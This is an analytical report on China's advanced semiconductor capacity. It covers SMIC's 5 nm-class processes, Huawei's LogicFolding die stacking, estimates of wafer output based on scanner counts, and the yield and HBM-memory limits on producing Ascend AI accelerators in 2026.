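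The American Enterprise Institute repeats an estimate that SMIC's 5 nm process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent, with yields as low as 20 percent. The cost figure probably refers to wafers rather than working chips, or to a time when yields were better than 20 percent. If a wafer cost 45 percent more and 20 percent of its dies worked, compared with, say, 80 percent at TSMC, each working die would cost nearly six times as much. A company with state support and few alternatives can afford to pay 50 percent more for a wafer. A 20 percent yield is a more serious problem because it wastes scarce machine time that money can't quickly replace.

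### What SMIC has reached

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC N+2 | About 93 | In phones since August 2023 |
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Older process that uses some EUV |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | In phones since late 2025 |
| SMIC N+4 | About 138 | Projection |
| SMIC N+5 | About 164 | Projection |
| TSMC N3P | About 224 | Process for Nvidia's Rubin accelerators |

TSMC's N3P is thus about twice as dense as N+3, and Epoch AI expects SMIC to stay behind by roughly that factor through 2030 as both companies improve their processes. The N+2 figure in the table is calculated from the size of its standard cells, the small blocks of transistors that designers repeat across a chip.

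The N+4 projection uses the same calculation. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could reduce cell height from 228 to 198 nm and the distance between gates from 57 to 54 nm. Each cell would then take up 18 percent less area, so about 21 percent more transistors would fit in the same space. Epoch AI also expects a gain of about 20 percent, but its figure may not be independent because it uses almost the same density for N+4.

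According to Ahmad and Wagner, each of those reductions is plausible by itself, but together they make N+4 harder than N+3 was. The third metal layer would have to tighten from 40 to about 35 nm, which would require quadruple patterning, and the second might need it too. SMIC has also already used several ways of saving space that don't depend on finer printing. For example, on N+3 it places electrical contacts directly on top of the working part of the transistor, which TSMC didn't do on N6. N+5 would need a bigger change, moving the power wiring to the back of the wafer.

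N+3 is 38 percent less dense than Intel's densest 18A cells by Ahmad and Wagner's measure. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* credits the Kirin 9030 Pro with 10 percent higher transistor density than an Intel processor made on 18A. But the 10 percent is the difference in spacing in the lowest metal layer, which doesn't by itself determine overall density.

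### The dispute over N+3 for AI chips

SMIC can clearly make phone processors on N+3, but it is less clear whether it can make much larger AI dies on the process at a reasonable yield. In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded that N+3 would not be viable for data centers. The firm expected the limits of DUV and the newness of the process to cause low yields on large dies. Three months earlier, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) had referred to N+3's "rapid maturity", but that was about a phone chip.

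Epoch AI, by contrast, considers the Ascend 950's logic dies to be made on N+3, and the 950PR is already on sale. These sales don't refute TechInsights' view of the yield, because TechInsights allowed that China might develop the process further for national pride without commercial success. The 950's dies are also smaller than the 910C's, which reduces the problem TechInsights described.

A 950 die of about 400 mm² is still nearly three times the size of a phone processor. Epoch AI calculates that if 70 percent of Kirin dies work, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would. At the same defect rate, about 35 percent of 400 mm² dies would work. That is a poor yield for a commercial foundry, but Huawei could accept it if it had enough wafers. N+3's real yield could be well above or below the assumed 70 percent.

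A teardown would show which process SMIC uses for the 950. An analyst would cut through a logic die and measure the spacing of its features. Metal lines every 32.5 nm and gates every 57 nm would indicate N+3, while 40 and 63 nm would indicate N+2. Such measurements settled a similar question in 2025, when Huawei's Kirin X90 laptop processor was rumored to use a new 5 nm-class process. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that it was an N+2 chip. Photographs of a die's surface are weaker evidence. Tom's Hardware could say only that SMIC was believed to have made the Ascend 910B on N+1, the predecessor of N+2.

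*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) benchmarks the computing and memory performance of Huawei's 950PR, so analysts outside the company can evidently get hold of the chip. Speed tests alone can't identify the process used to make a chip, because its design affects its speed as much as the manufacturing does.

A teardown of one chip would reveal little about yield, because any chip on sale is one that worked. Evidence on yield would have to come from SMIC's records, from the price Huawei pays per working die, or from a count of N+3 wafers to compare with shipments. Tests on many 950s could also help, because if the number of cores Huawei had switched off were large and varied from chip to chip, it would probably be salvaging partly defective dies. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the full set of masks for N+3. From that, an analyst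 can count how many exposures a wafer needs, which helps in estimating output from the number of scanners.

N+3 is the more likely process for the 950, but this has not been confirmed. If the dies are made on N+2 instead, SMIC is probably getting more wafers from each scanner and better yields than in forecasts based on N+3. Huawei would also have more room to improve its chips by moving to N+3 later.

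### LogicFolding

Huawei's longer-term answer to the density problem is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. Chipmakers already stack memory on logic, as AMD does in processors with extra cache on a separate die. LogicFolding goes further and divides a single block of logic between two dies bonded face to face. Signals that would have crossed the chip on long horizontal wires can take a short vertical route, which saves time and power.

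The first chip to use it is the Kirin 9050 Pro, which Huawei's papers call the Kirin 2026. Huawei launched the chip in September 2026 in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2 (TechNode, 2026). The Chinese video channel Geekerwan took the chip apart and found most of the computing circuits on an upper die made on N+3 (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). The lower die holds cache memory and input and output circuits, and SMIC appears to have made it on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes.

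The factory joins the dies by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads on one die to copper pads on the other without solder. The pads are 1.5 micrometers apart and form about 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15 percent carry signals, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026). Power and outside signals reach the upper die through about 80,000 vertical channels in the lower one. Bùi reports that the space kept clear around these channels takes up about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area.

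Huawei reports that the folded chip has 238 million transistors per square millimeter, about 54 percent more than the Kirin 9030 Pro's 155 million. These figures can't be compared directly with those for N+3 or TSMC's N3P because Huawei counts transistors differently. Its method gives 155 million for the Kirin 9030 Pro, whose process Ahmad and Wagner put at 113 million. For the folded chip, Huawei also counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one. Converted to Ahmad and Wagner's measure, the folded chip has about 174 million transistors per square millimeter of footprint, well below N3P's 224 million.

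Folding also uses more silicon, so SMIC has to process more wafer area for each processor. Each of the two dies measures about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), so one chip needs 241 mm², compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. LogicFolding fits more transistors into a phone by stacking two layers, which together hold 238 million per square millimeter of the chip's footprint by Huawei's count. That is only 119 million per square millimeter of silicon, fewer than on the older, flat chip.

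The reported power savings are larger. TrendForce, citing a paper by He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's semiconductor business, reports that at equal performance, power use fell by 41 percent in the main processor core, 58 percent in the graphics unit and 66 percent in the AI unit. The core's result is the cleanest test of folding. TechSoda reports that the core's voltage fell from 1.1 to 0.9 volts. Because switching power varies roughly with the square of the voltage, that drop would cut power by about 33 percent. Shorter wires could plausibly account for the rest.

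The figure for the AI unit is harder to interpret. The unit does the same amount of work at a 63 percent lower frequency, so it must do about 2.7 times as much in each cycle. That normally takes more circuitry, and a designer with enough silicon can also save power on a flat chip by adding circuitry and running it at a lower frequency.

Large AI dies are much harder to stack, partly because of yield. If the factory bonds whole wafers together, a bad die on either wafer wastes the good die it is bonded to. TechSoda quotes a Taiwanese academic, B.W. Yang, who says Huawei favors this method because the machines for it are easier to get. The Kirin's equally sized dies are consistent with that account. Epoch AI assumes a 70 percent yield for a phone die. On that assumption, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, compared with roughly one in eight stacks of dies the size of the 950's and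 about 1 percent of stacks of 800 mm² dies. Bonding failures would lower all these yields further. A factory could avoid much of the waste by testing dies first and bonding only good ones, but it would then have to place each die separately with great precision.

Heat is the other main difficulty. A phone processor draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend AI chip draws hundreds. In a stack, heat from one die has to escape through the other, and current for the upper die has to pass through the lower one. Larger dies also warp more, which makes their millions of copper pads harder to line up. TrendForce cites reports that warping, alignment and design software will need another three to five years of work.

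Even the phone chip may be difficult to make in quantity. IT之家 reports a commentator's guess that yields of the complete package are still low. The guess is based on Huawei using the chip only in the Mate 90 Pro Max and models above it. This is weak evidence, because a company might also do that just to make its expensive phones more attractive.

Huawei plans to use several generations of phone chips to improve the process before applying it to AI accelerators. Phones suit this because their chips are small and run cool, and Huawei sells enough phones to learn from its mistakes. On the roadmap Epoch AI describes, the first folded accelerator is the Ascend 990 in 2030. Huawei's September 2026 revision kept the 980 in 2029, so it gives no reason to expect the 990 sooner. Nvidia is due to ship stacked logic in 2028, on a far denser TSMC process. A folded Ascend will need about twice as much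 logic silicon as a flat chip with the same footprint, which will add to the demand for SMIC's wafers.

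## Estimating wafer output from the number of machines

Every advanced wafer passes through an immersion scanner dozens of times, so the number of scanners limits how many wafers a factory can process. One formula gives the limit:

*wafers per month = scanners × wafers per hour × 730 × availability ÷ immersion exposures per wafer*

An average month has 730 hours. Wafers per hour is the speed a scanner sustains in normal production, counting a wafer once for each exposure. Availability is the share of the month the scanner spends on production wafers rather than idle, under repair or running tests. The formula leaves out the coarser layers, which factories can print on older and simpler machines.

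If a scanner exposes 150 wafers an hour and is available 85 percent of the time, it makes about 93,000 exposures a month. If each wafer needs 45 immersion exposures, that is enough for about 2,070 wafers. A factory would then need about 29 scanners to process 60,000 wafers a month and about 48 to process 100,000. The assumed speed, availability and number of exposures are round numbers within plausible ranges, not measurements from SMIC's factories.

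### How far off the inputs could be

ASML's advertised speeds are much higher than 150 wafers an hour. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i* lists 295, and its *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Fi* lists 330 for a machine with looser overlay. Scanners don't sustain these speeds all day, partly because they lose time between batches of wafers. The best daily total that ASML reports for the NXT:2000i, which is rated at 275 wafers an hour, is 4,600, or an average of 192 an hour. According to ASML's *DUV lithography systems*, the newest immersion machines can exceed 6,000 a day, or 250 an hour.

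Those are ASML's best results, and a factory that relies on multi-patterning has a reason to run its scanners more slowly. At high speed, bubbles form in the water under the lens and droplets stay behind on the wafer, which worsens overlay, according to Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* (2026). The same article puts the minimum for a commercially viable scanner at around 100 wafers an hour.

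There is no public figure for the availability of SMIC's scanners. Factory utilization, the share of its capacity that a factory uses, is a rough guide. TrendForce reports that SMIC's utilization was 93.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and that the company plans to keep it around 95 percent and reserve the rest for research. SemiAnalysis' *Lithography intensity and long term* gives a long-run industry average of about 80 percent. A factory's stated capacity normally already allows for some downtime, so scanner availability could be lower than either number.

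The number of immersion exposures is harder to establish. Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Lithography Choices* reports an ASML comparison in which a 7 nm-class chip took 34 lithography steps with immersion multi-patterning and 9 with EUV. An advanced chip needs far more than 9 lithography steps in total, so the comparison probably covers only the layers that would switch to EUV. If so, 34 is a minimum, because any other immersion layers would add to it.

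At the other extreme, a 2018 SemiWiki presentation by the industry analyst Scotten Jones describes a 7 nm process with 83 masks and no EUV. The American Enterprise Institute's similar figure of more than 80 steps comes from Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm Fab Challenges*, a 2016 article that predates mass production of 7 nm-class chips. Both totals include layers that don't need an immersion scanner. Patel, Ahmad and Xie's 2023 count of about 40 critical layers at SMIC is the best basis for the figure of 45 in the example.

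| | Cautious | Example | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers per hour | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| Availability | 80% | 85% | 95% |
| Immersion exposures per wafer | 60 | 45 | 34 |
| **Wafers per scanner per month** | **970** | **2,070** | **5,100** |
| Scanners for 60,000 wafers a month | 62 | 29 | 12 |
| Scanners for 100,000 wafers a month | 103 | 48 | 20 |

The cautious and optimistic results differ by a factor of five. Both are unlikely, because each would require all three inputs to be off in the same direction, but the example could plausibly be off by a factor of two.

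The move from N+2 to N+3 may have added less scanner time than the finer spacing suggests. An analysis on the SemiWiki forum infers from images of the finished chips that the four lowest metal layers need 14 exposures on N+2 and 14 or 15 on N+3. Most of the exposures on both processes are for cutting the lines into segments, and the extra round of spacers needs none. The connections between the two lowest layers may also need one more exposure. Two extra exposures would raise the example's total from 45 to 47 and reduce each scanner's output by only 4 percent. The analysis attributes N+3's difficulties more to yield and to control of deposition and etching than to the number of exposures.

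### The estimate of several million wafers

In April 2026 the American Enterprise Institute used similar arithmetic to argue that China already has enough scanners for very high output. ASML shipped 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of sales, so the institute estimates they received about 90. At 275 wafers an hour, a scanner could make 2.4 million wafer passes a year. The institute concludes that the 90 machines could sustain production of several million 7 nm-class wafers.

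The arithmetic is correct, but a scanner would have to process 275 wafers an hour, every hour of the year, to make 2.4 million passes. Ninety scanners running at that rate would make about 217 million passes a year, enough for 4.8 million wafers at 45 exposures each, or 400,000 wafers a month. The highest detailed estimate of SMIC's advanced capacity at the end of 2025 is 45,000 wafers a month.

Assuming more realistic speeds closes only part of the gap. At the example's 150 wafers an hour and 85 percent availability, the 90 scanners, which are only one year's purchases, could still process about 186,000 advanced wafers a month, about four times the 45,000.

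Most of the remaining difference is probably due to scanners used for other chips, since factories that make memory or 28 nm-class logic chips also need immersion scanners. Patel and colleagues put the capacity of CXMT, China's main maker of working memory, at just over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025. Assuming for illustration that each wafer needs only 15 immersion exposures, CXMT alone would need about 40 scanners. ASML has said that most of the DUV machines it sells to China are for older chips and less demanding layers, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023), though that statement covers simpler DUV machines as well as immersion scanners. The 600 in the headline is a mistranslation of ASML's worldwide annual production target and should not be used to estimate China's fleet.

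Overlay also limits which scanners can print which layers. The institute thinks most of the 90 machines belong to the NXT:1980Fi series, which ASML markets for "mid-critical" layers. SMIC can use these machines for more demanding work, at some risk to yield, or save its better scanners for the hardest layers. According to the SemiWiki analysis, SMIC has at least nine better scanners, five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i. If these nine made all 45 exposures, they could process about 19,000 wafers a month. If they made only the 15 exposures for the lowest metal layers, and SMIC had enough 1980-series machines to do the rest, they could support about 56,000 wafers a month.

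A scanner is also of little use without the other machines on a production line. In early 2026 SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might not yet have the supporting equipment, so some of what it had bought might not form production lines that year. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* takes this as a sign of trouble with advanced production. Zhao didn't say which machines he meant or what they were for, so they could equally have been for older chips.

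Outsiders can't easily tell how SMIC divides its scanners between advanced and older chips. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) describes two SMIC factories joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One makes advanced chips and is under US restrictions, while the other could import machines for older chips. The two can work as one factory, so a count of the scanners in the restricted building would miss any in the other building that process its wafers.

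The institute's figure is a poor estimate of current production, but it shows that China could make many more advanced wafers without buying another scanner. SMIC or the government could move machines from older chips and memory to advanced logic, but China would then make fewer older chips and memory chips. Taking scanners from CXMT could also worsen the memory shortage.

### What the published capacity figures count

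| Source | Wafers a month | What the figure counts | Scanners needed, using the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 45,000 at end-2025 | SMIC's capacity, 7 nm class and below | 22 |
| Same | 60,000 in 2026 | Same, forecast | 29 |
| Same | 80,000 in 2027 | Same, forecast | 39 |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | Under 20,000 | China's output, 7 nm and 5 nm classes | Under 10 |
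| Same | 100,000 in one to two years | Same, goal | 48 |
| Same | A further 500,000 by 2030 | Same, goal | About 240 more |

The Nikkei figures come from TrendForce's summary of the Japanese newspaper's report, *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Industry sources also told CSIS of a target of 50,000 wafers a month. That is close to Patel and colleagues' figure for the end of 2025, but because it is a target, it doesn't confirm their estimate of what SMIC has installed.

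The figures for the next two years differ in scope. Patel and colleagues forecast 80,000 for SMIC alone in 2027, while Nikkei's figure of 100,000 is a goal for the whole country. Both could come true if other factories supplied the remaining 20,000.

The figures for the present are much harder to reconcile. Nikkei's figure covers more companies than Patel and colleagues' but is less than half as large. Part of the gap could come from the difference between capacity and output, since a factory that is expanding finishes fewer wafers than it starts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to get from a blank wafer to a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. The time inside SMIC's factory must be shorter, because the eight months include packaging, but wafers that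 came out in February 2026 may still have gone in during the summer or autumn of 2025, when SMIC had less capacity. This delay would explain the whole gap only if SMIC had more than doubled its advanced capacity in about half a year, so some of the disagreement is probably real.

The number of scanners can't show which estimate is right. With the example's assumptions, the higher one needs 22 scanners and the lower one fewer than 10, and Chinese companies bought far more than 22 in 2024 alone. Reports of shortages are also consistent with both estimates, because the 15 chipmakers that Liang and Li count as competing for SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity could have used up 45,000 wafers a month as well as 20,000. Patel and colleagues expected Ascend to need at most 20,000 of SMIC's wafers a month. That is all of SMIC's advanced capacity by Nikkei's estimate, but less than half by theirs, which would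 leave the rest for phone processors and other companies' chips.

Epoch AI thinks memory limits Huawei's chip production more than SMIC's wafer output does in 2026, but that wafer output could become the bottleneck later if Huawei uses more logic silicon per gigabyte of memory.

In a note quoted by Tom's Hardware, the bank UBS says the "combined capacity expansion" of several advanced factories could be 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month or more in 2026, up from 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025. In both of its articles, Tom's Hardware treats these numbers as China's total capacity for all chips of the 22 nm class and below, rather than as an expansion. If that is correct, 7 nm-class capacity would have to be much smaller than Patel and colleagues say.

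But the quotation describes expansion, which normally means capacity added during the year. That reading also fits better with the target UBS reports, 150,000 to 160,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027. Additions of 30,000 to 50,000 in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 in 2026 total 80,000 to 110,000, and another year at a similar or slightly faster pace would bring China close to the target. If 50,000 to 60,000 were the total capacity in 2026, it would have to almost triple in 2027. UBS's numbers may also include 22 nm and 28 nm-class chips, so they are weak evidence of 7 nm-class capacity under either reading.

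### Whether the expansion plans are plausible

SMIC's overall plans provide a rough check on the forecasts. Zhao expected the company to add about 40,000 wafers a month, measured in 300 mm wafers, across all types of chip during 2026. Patel and colleagues forecast an increase of 15,000 for advanced chips, a little over a third of that total. This is ambitious for a company whose advanced lines are a small part of its business, but possible.

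SMIC's total capacity reached 1.1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce, or about 490,000 wafers at 300 mm. Confusing the two units is a common error. Advanced capacity of 45,000 to 60,000 300 mm wafers a month would be 9 to 12 percent of the total.

Nikkei's goal of 100,000 is much more demanding. If China really started from fewer than 20,000, it would have to add more than 80,000 within two years, or twice SMIC's entire planned expansion for 2026. SMIC could expand by more than it had planned, since Zhao said in August 2026 that the company was reconsidering its plans and could install more equipment in existing factories that have space. If China instead started from 45,000, as Patel and colleagues estimate, it would need only slightly more than a doubling to reach 100,000.

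Meeting the 2030 goal of an additional 500,000 wafers a month would take about 240 more scanners under the example's assumptions, with none of them used for memory or older chips. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion scanners worldwide in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China begins mass production of domestic immersion DUV lithography machines*. China would therefore need almost two years of ASML's worldwide shipments, or a large supply of its own machines. Some headlines give the 2030 goal as 500,000 in total, which would still require about 190 scanners beyond those for the first 100,000.

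### Hua Hong and Huawei's own factories

Hua Hong will add little 7 nm-class output in the near term. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* cites a report that the company can now make 7 nm-class chips and expects to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Under the example's assumptions, producing 5,000 wafers a month would require only two or three immersion scanners. Hua Hong is also expanding its 22 nm and 28 nm-class production, so not all of its new capacity is for 7 nm-class chips.

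Huawei's own factories are the largest unknown. Patel and colleagues leave them out of their SMIC figures and note reports that the factories' combined production could exceed SMIC's in 2026. Tom's Hardware claims only that two dedicated Huawei factories, whose ownership is unclear, could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. If SMIC's advanced capacity was 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, matching it would take about 22 more scanners, along with all the other equipment.

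*Fab Whack-A-Mole* estimated that a network of companies linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, which would make the network the world's fourth-largest buyer. Advanced logic wafer output can't be estimated directly from this spending, because the network also makes memory, packaging and optical components, and Patel and colleagues think Huawei bought some machines to copy them.

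The factories that Nikkei names seem to be at an early stage. TrendForce describes Pengxinwei as a center for Huawei's chip development and pilot production. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies is aiming for processes more advanced than 10 nm. A pilot line needs only a few scanners and a small number of wafers to show that a process works. In September 2026, when Eric Xu was asking suppliers to add capacity faster, Huawei's factories had probably not come close to doubling China's advanced output. They could still make a large difference to output in 2027 or 2028, which a forecast that covers only SMIC would miss.

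## From wafers to finished chips: yield, packaging and memory

SMIC's wafer output limits how many Ascend accelerators Huawei can build. Defective dies and failed packages reduce that number further, and every accelerator also needs memory, which comes from other factories.

### How many accelerators one wafer makes

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

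*dies per wafer = π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)*

Here d is the diameter of the wafer, 300 mm, and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The formula gives 459 dies of 137 mm², 143 of 400 mm² or 80 of 665 mm².

The simplest formula for yield is:

*die yield = exp(−A × D)*

D is the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. The formula assumes that defects land at random and that a single one ruins a die. Under these assumptions, doubling the area of a die squares its yield, so a 70 percent yield becomes 49 percent.

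Epoch AI's figure of 70 percent yield for a 137 mm² phone die implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. At that density, an 800 mm² die would average 2.1 defects and yield would be 12 percent. The same density can be used to estimate yields for Huawei's accelerators.

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies in each accelerator | Two of about 665 mm² | Two of about 400 mm² |
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
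| Die yield | 18% | 35% |
| Working dies per wafer | 14 | 51 |
| Accelerators per wafer, at 75% packaging yield | 5 | 19 |

A 950 contains 60 percent as much logic silicon as a 910C, but a wafer yields more than three times as many 950s because smaller dies fit better on the wafer and fail less often. Making 1.5 million 950s a year would take about 79,000 wafers, or 6,600 wafer starts a month. Making the same number of 910Cs would take about 23,000 wafer starts a month.

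These results depend on the 70 percent figure, which is Epoch AI's round number for a phone chip, not a measurement. They also assume the same defect density for both accelerators, although SMIC makes 910C dies on the older N+2 process and probably makes 950 dies on N+3.

The simple yield formula also tends to underestimate the yield of large dies. Defects cluster, so some dies have several and others have none. One common correction, a negative binomial formula with a clustering parameter of 2, raises the estimated yield of the 800 mm² die from 12 to 22 percent and that of the 950 die from 35 to 41 percent. Huawei can also sell dies with a few faulty cores switched off.

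Industry sources told CSIS in 2025 that roughly 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Epoch AI assumes 80 percent. Neither figure is for the 950.

### What the reported yields imply

Published die yields conflict, partly because they refer to different dies. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports that Morgan Stanley estimated a 30 percent yield for the 910B in 2025 and expected 70 percent by 2027. The 910B uses one die of the same design as the 910C's two, so a 30 percent yield is considerably better than the 18 percent in the example.

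In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an interview from autumn 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations gave two sets of assumptions. The set he called generous had a 30 percent die yield, a 75 percent packaging yield and half of the wafers going to Ascend. The lower set had a 10 percent die yield, a 50 percent packaging yield and a quarter of the wafers going to Ascend. McGuire formerly worked on technology policy at the State Department and the National Security Council, but he presented these numbers as assumptions, not intelligence.

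The American Enterprise Institute gives a low yield estimate of 20 percent for SMIC's 5 nm process but doesn't state the die size. Its footnote leads to a news report from March 2025, months before the first N+3 phone went on sale, so the estimate may be out of date. The lobbying group FDD Action repeats the figure in *Secure Line Readout* (2026) as 20 percent "relative to Taiwan", which could also mean one fifth of Taiwan's yield.

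The next table applies each yield to the 950. Where a source gives a yield for a different die, the simple formula converts it.

| Assumed die yield | Packaging yield | 950s per wafer | Wafer starts a month for 1.5 million 950s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on a 665 mm² die | 75% | 43 | 2,900 |
| 30% on a 665 mm² die | 75% | 26 | 4,800 |
| 70% on a 137 mm² die | 75% | 19 | 6,600 |
| 30% on a 950 die | 75% | 16 | 7,700 |
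| 20% on a 950 die | 75% | 11 | 11,600 |
| 10% on a 950 die | 50% | 4 | 35,000 |

Every row but the last is within analysts' estimates of SMIC's capacity, including Nikkei's low estimate of under 20,000 wafers a month. The last row would take most of the 45,000 a month that Patel and colleagues estimated for the end of 2025. If Ascend received only a quarter of the wafers, as McGuire's lower set of assumptions has it, SMIC would need 140,000 a month, and Huawei could not come near its 2026 plans.

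If the 20 percent yield were for a die the size of a phone chip, fewer than 1 percent of the larger Ascend 950 dies would work, and Huawei would need about 250,000 wafers a month for 1.5 million Ascend 950s. That is hard to reconcile with the chip being on sale, even in modest volume.

### Foreign memory

The 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, each holding 16 gigabytes. Chinese companies obtained most of their stacks just before US controls made it illegal to sell them. The Commerce Department announced the controls on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent 11.4 million stacks to China, 7 million of them that month. Other suppliers brought the total to about 13 million.

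Each 910C uses eight memory stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, the number Patel and colleagues give. But a failed package usually wastes its memory as well as its logic dies. With a 75 percent packaging yield, the same stacks would be enough for only 1.2 million working 910Cs.

Packaging yield is especially important when memory is scarce. Raising it from 75 to 90 percent would give Huawei a fifth more accelerators from the same memory. A higher die yield would only add to the stock of logic dies that can't be used until more memory is available.

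Epoch AI's estimate of the memory Huawei had left at the start of 2026 works out to 2.8 million stacks, enough for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of the 13 million stacks, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. About 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs used 7.6 million of those, including the stacks lost in packages that failed.

The remainder is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stacks because it is a small difference between two large numbers. The stockpile would support about 150,000 910Cs if Huawei received 70 percent of the stacks instead of 80, and about 410,000 if it received 90 percent.

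Some foreign HBM still gets into China illegally. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, relays a report on one method by The Information, a technology news site. US rules ban exports of HBM by itself, but the restrictions on a package depend on its processor. A smuggler therefore has packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak for data centers. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China, where workshops heat them, remove the memory and throw the processors away. Many stacks crack or warp in the process.

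Nobody has a reliable figure for how much restricted HBM arrives this way. Epoch AI estimates the amount by treating any unusual increase in the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors allegedly involved in smuggling, as sales of restricted HBM at $15 a gigabyte. Patel and colleagues thought this route had closed by September 2025, after they exposed it.

Prices have also risen since then. A Shenzhen broker quoted by Stan said that an HBM3E unit cost several hundred dollars a year ago and about $4,000 now. If a unit is a 24-gigabyte stack, that is about $167 a gigabyte, 11 times what Epoch AI assumes. If the distributors raised their prices too, the same revenue would mean they sold much less memory. But Epoch AI's method misses any memory smuggled through channels other than those two companies.

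### Chinese memory

The memory maker CXMT is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity. Each added layer in an HBM stack lowers the yield. If each layer succeeded 95 percent of the time, 66 percent of eight-layer stacks and 54 percent of twelve-layer stacks would work.

The Ascend 950DT has only four memory stacks, but they have to be faster and larger than those in the 910C. Huawei lists versions with 96 and 144 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes the 2026 units are the 96-gigabyte version, because it thinks CXMT is more likely to be mass-producing eight-layer stacks than twelve-layer ones.

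Epoch AI's forecast of Chinese HBM relies on SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT will devote to it.

| End of year | CXMT wafer starts a month for HBM | Huawei's assumed share of that year's output |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 | — |
| 2026 | 30,000 | 75% |
| 2027 | 55,000 | 70% |
| 2028 | 100,000 | 65% |

The model adds a tenth as much HBM from XMC, a smaller producer, and allocates all of it to Huawei. Huawei's share of CXMT's output falls because other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba, also need HBM.

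Output in 2026 also depends on when the increase happens. Epoch AI treats each figure as the rate at the end of the year and assumes a five-month lag from memory wafer to accelerator. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of 2026 output from Chinese HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Most wafers that CXMT starts in the second half of 2026 will end up in accelerators in 2027.

Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese memory would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026, assuming CXMT supplied about 2 million stacks. Each 950DT uses four stacks, so 2 million would be enough for up to 500,000 950DTs before packaging losses, if CXMT could make the type of stack the chip needs.

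Huawei is also designing its own HBM and plans to present a paper on it at a chip conference in February 2027, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026). A new design could make better use of Chinese memory dies, but a factory would still have to make and stack the dies.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI builds its median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends from four sources of memory. The last column of the table gives each group's computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, an accelerator that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI gives only the total, so the split is calculated using its method.

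| Accelerator | Source of memory | Units | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled foreign HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| **Total** | | **1,500,000** | **880,000** |

The estimate of 430,000 910Cs is higher than the 280,000 calculated earlier because Epoch AI assumes that some 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled HBM. That would have left enough HBM in the stockpile to make another 150,000 in 2026.

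Only 240,000 of the accelerators use Chinese HBM, and they provide about 14 percent of the computing power. Accelerators with foreign HBM provide more than 40 percent, so Huawei will have to replace a large part of its 2026 supply when the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. Epoch AI expects that to happen this year.

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would make about a quarter as many accelerators, with less than 4 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that figure reaches only 6 percent.

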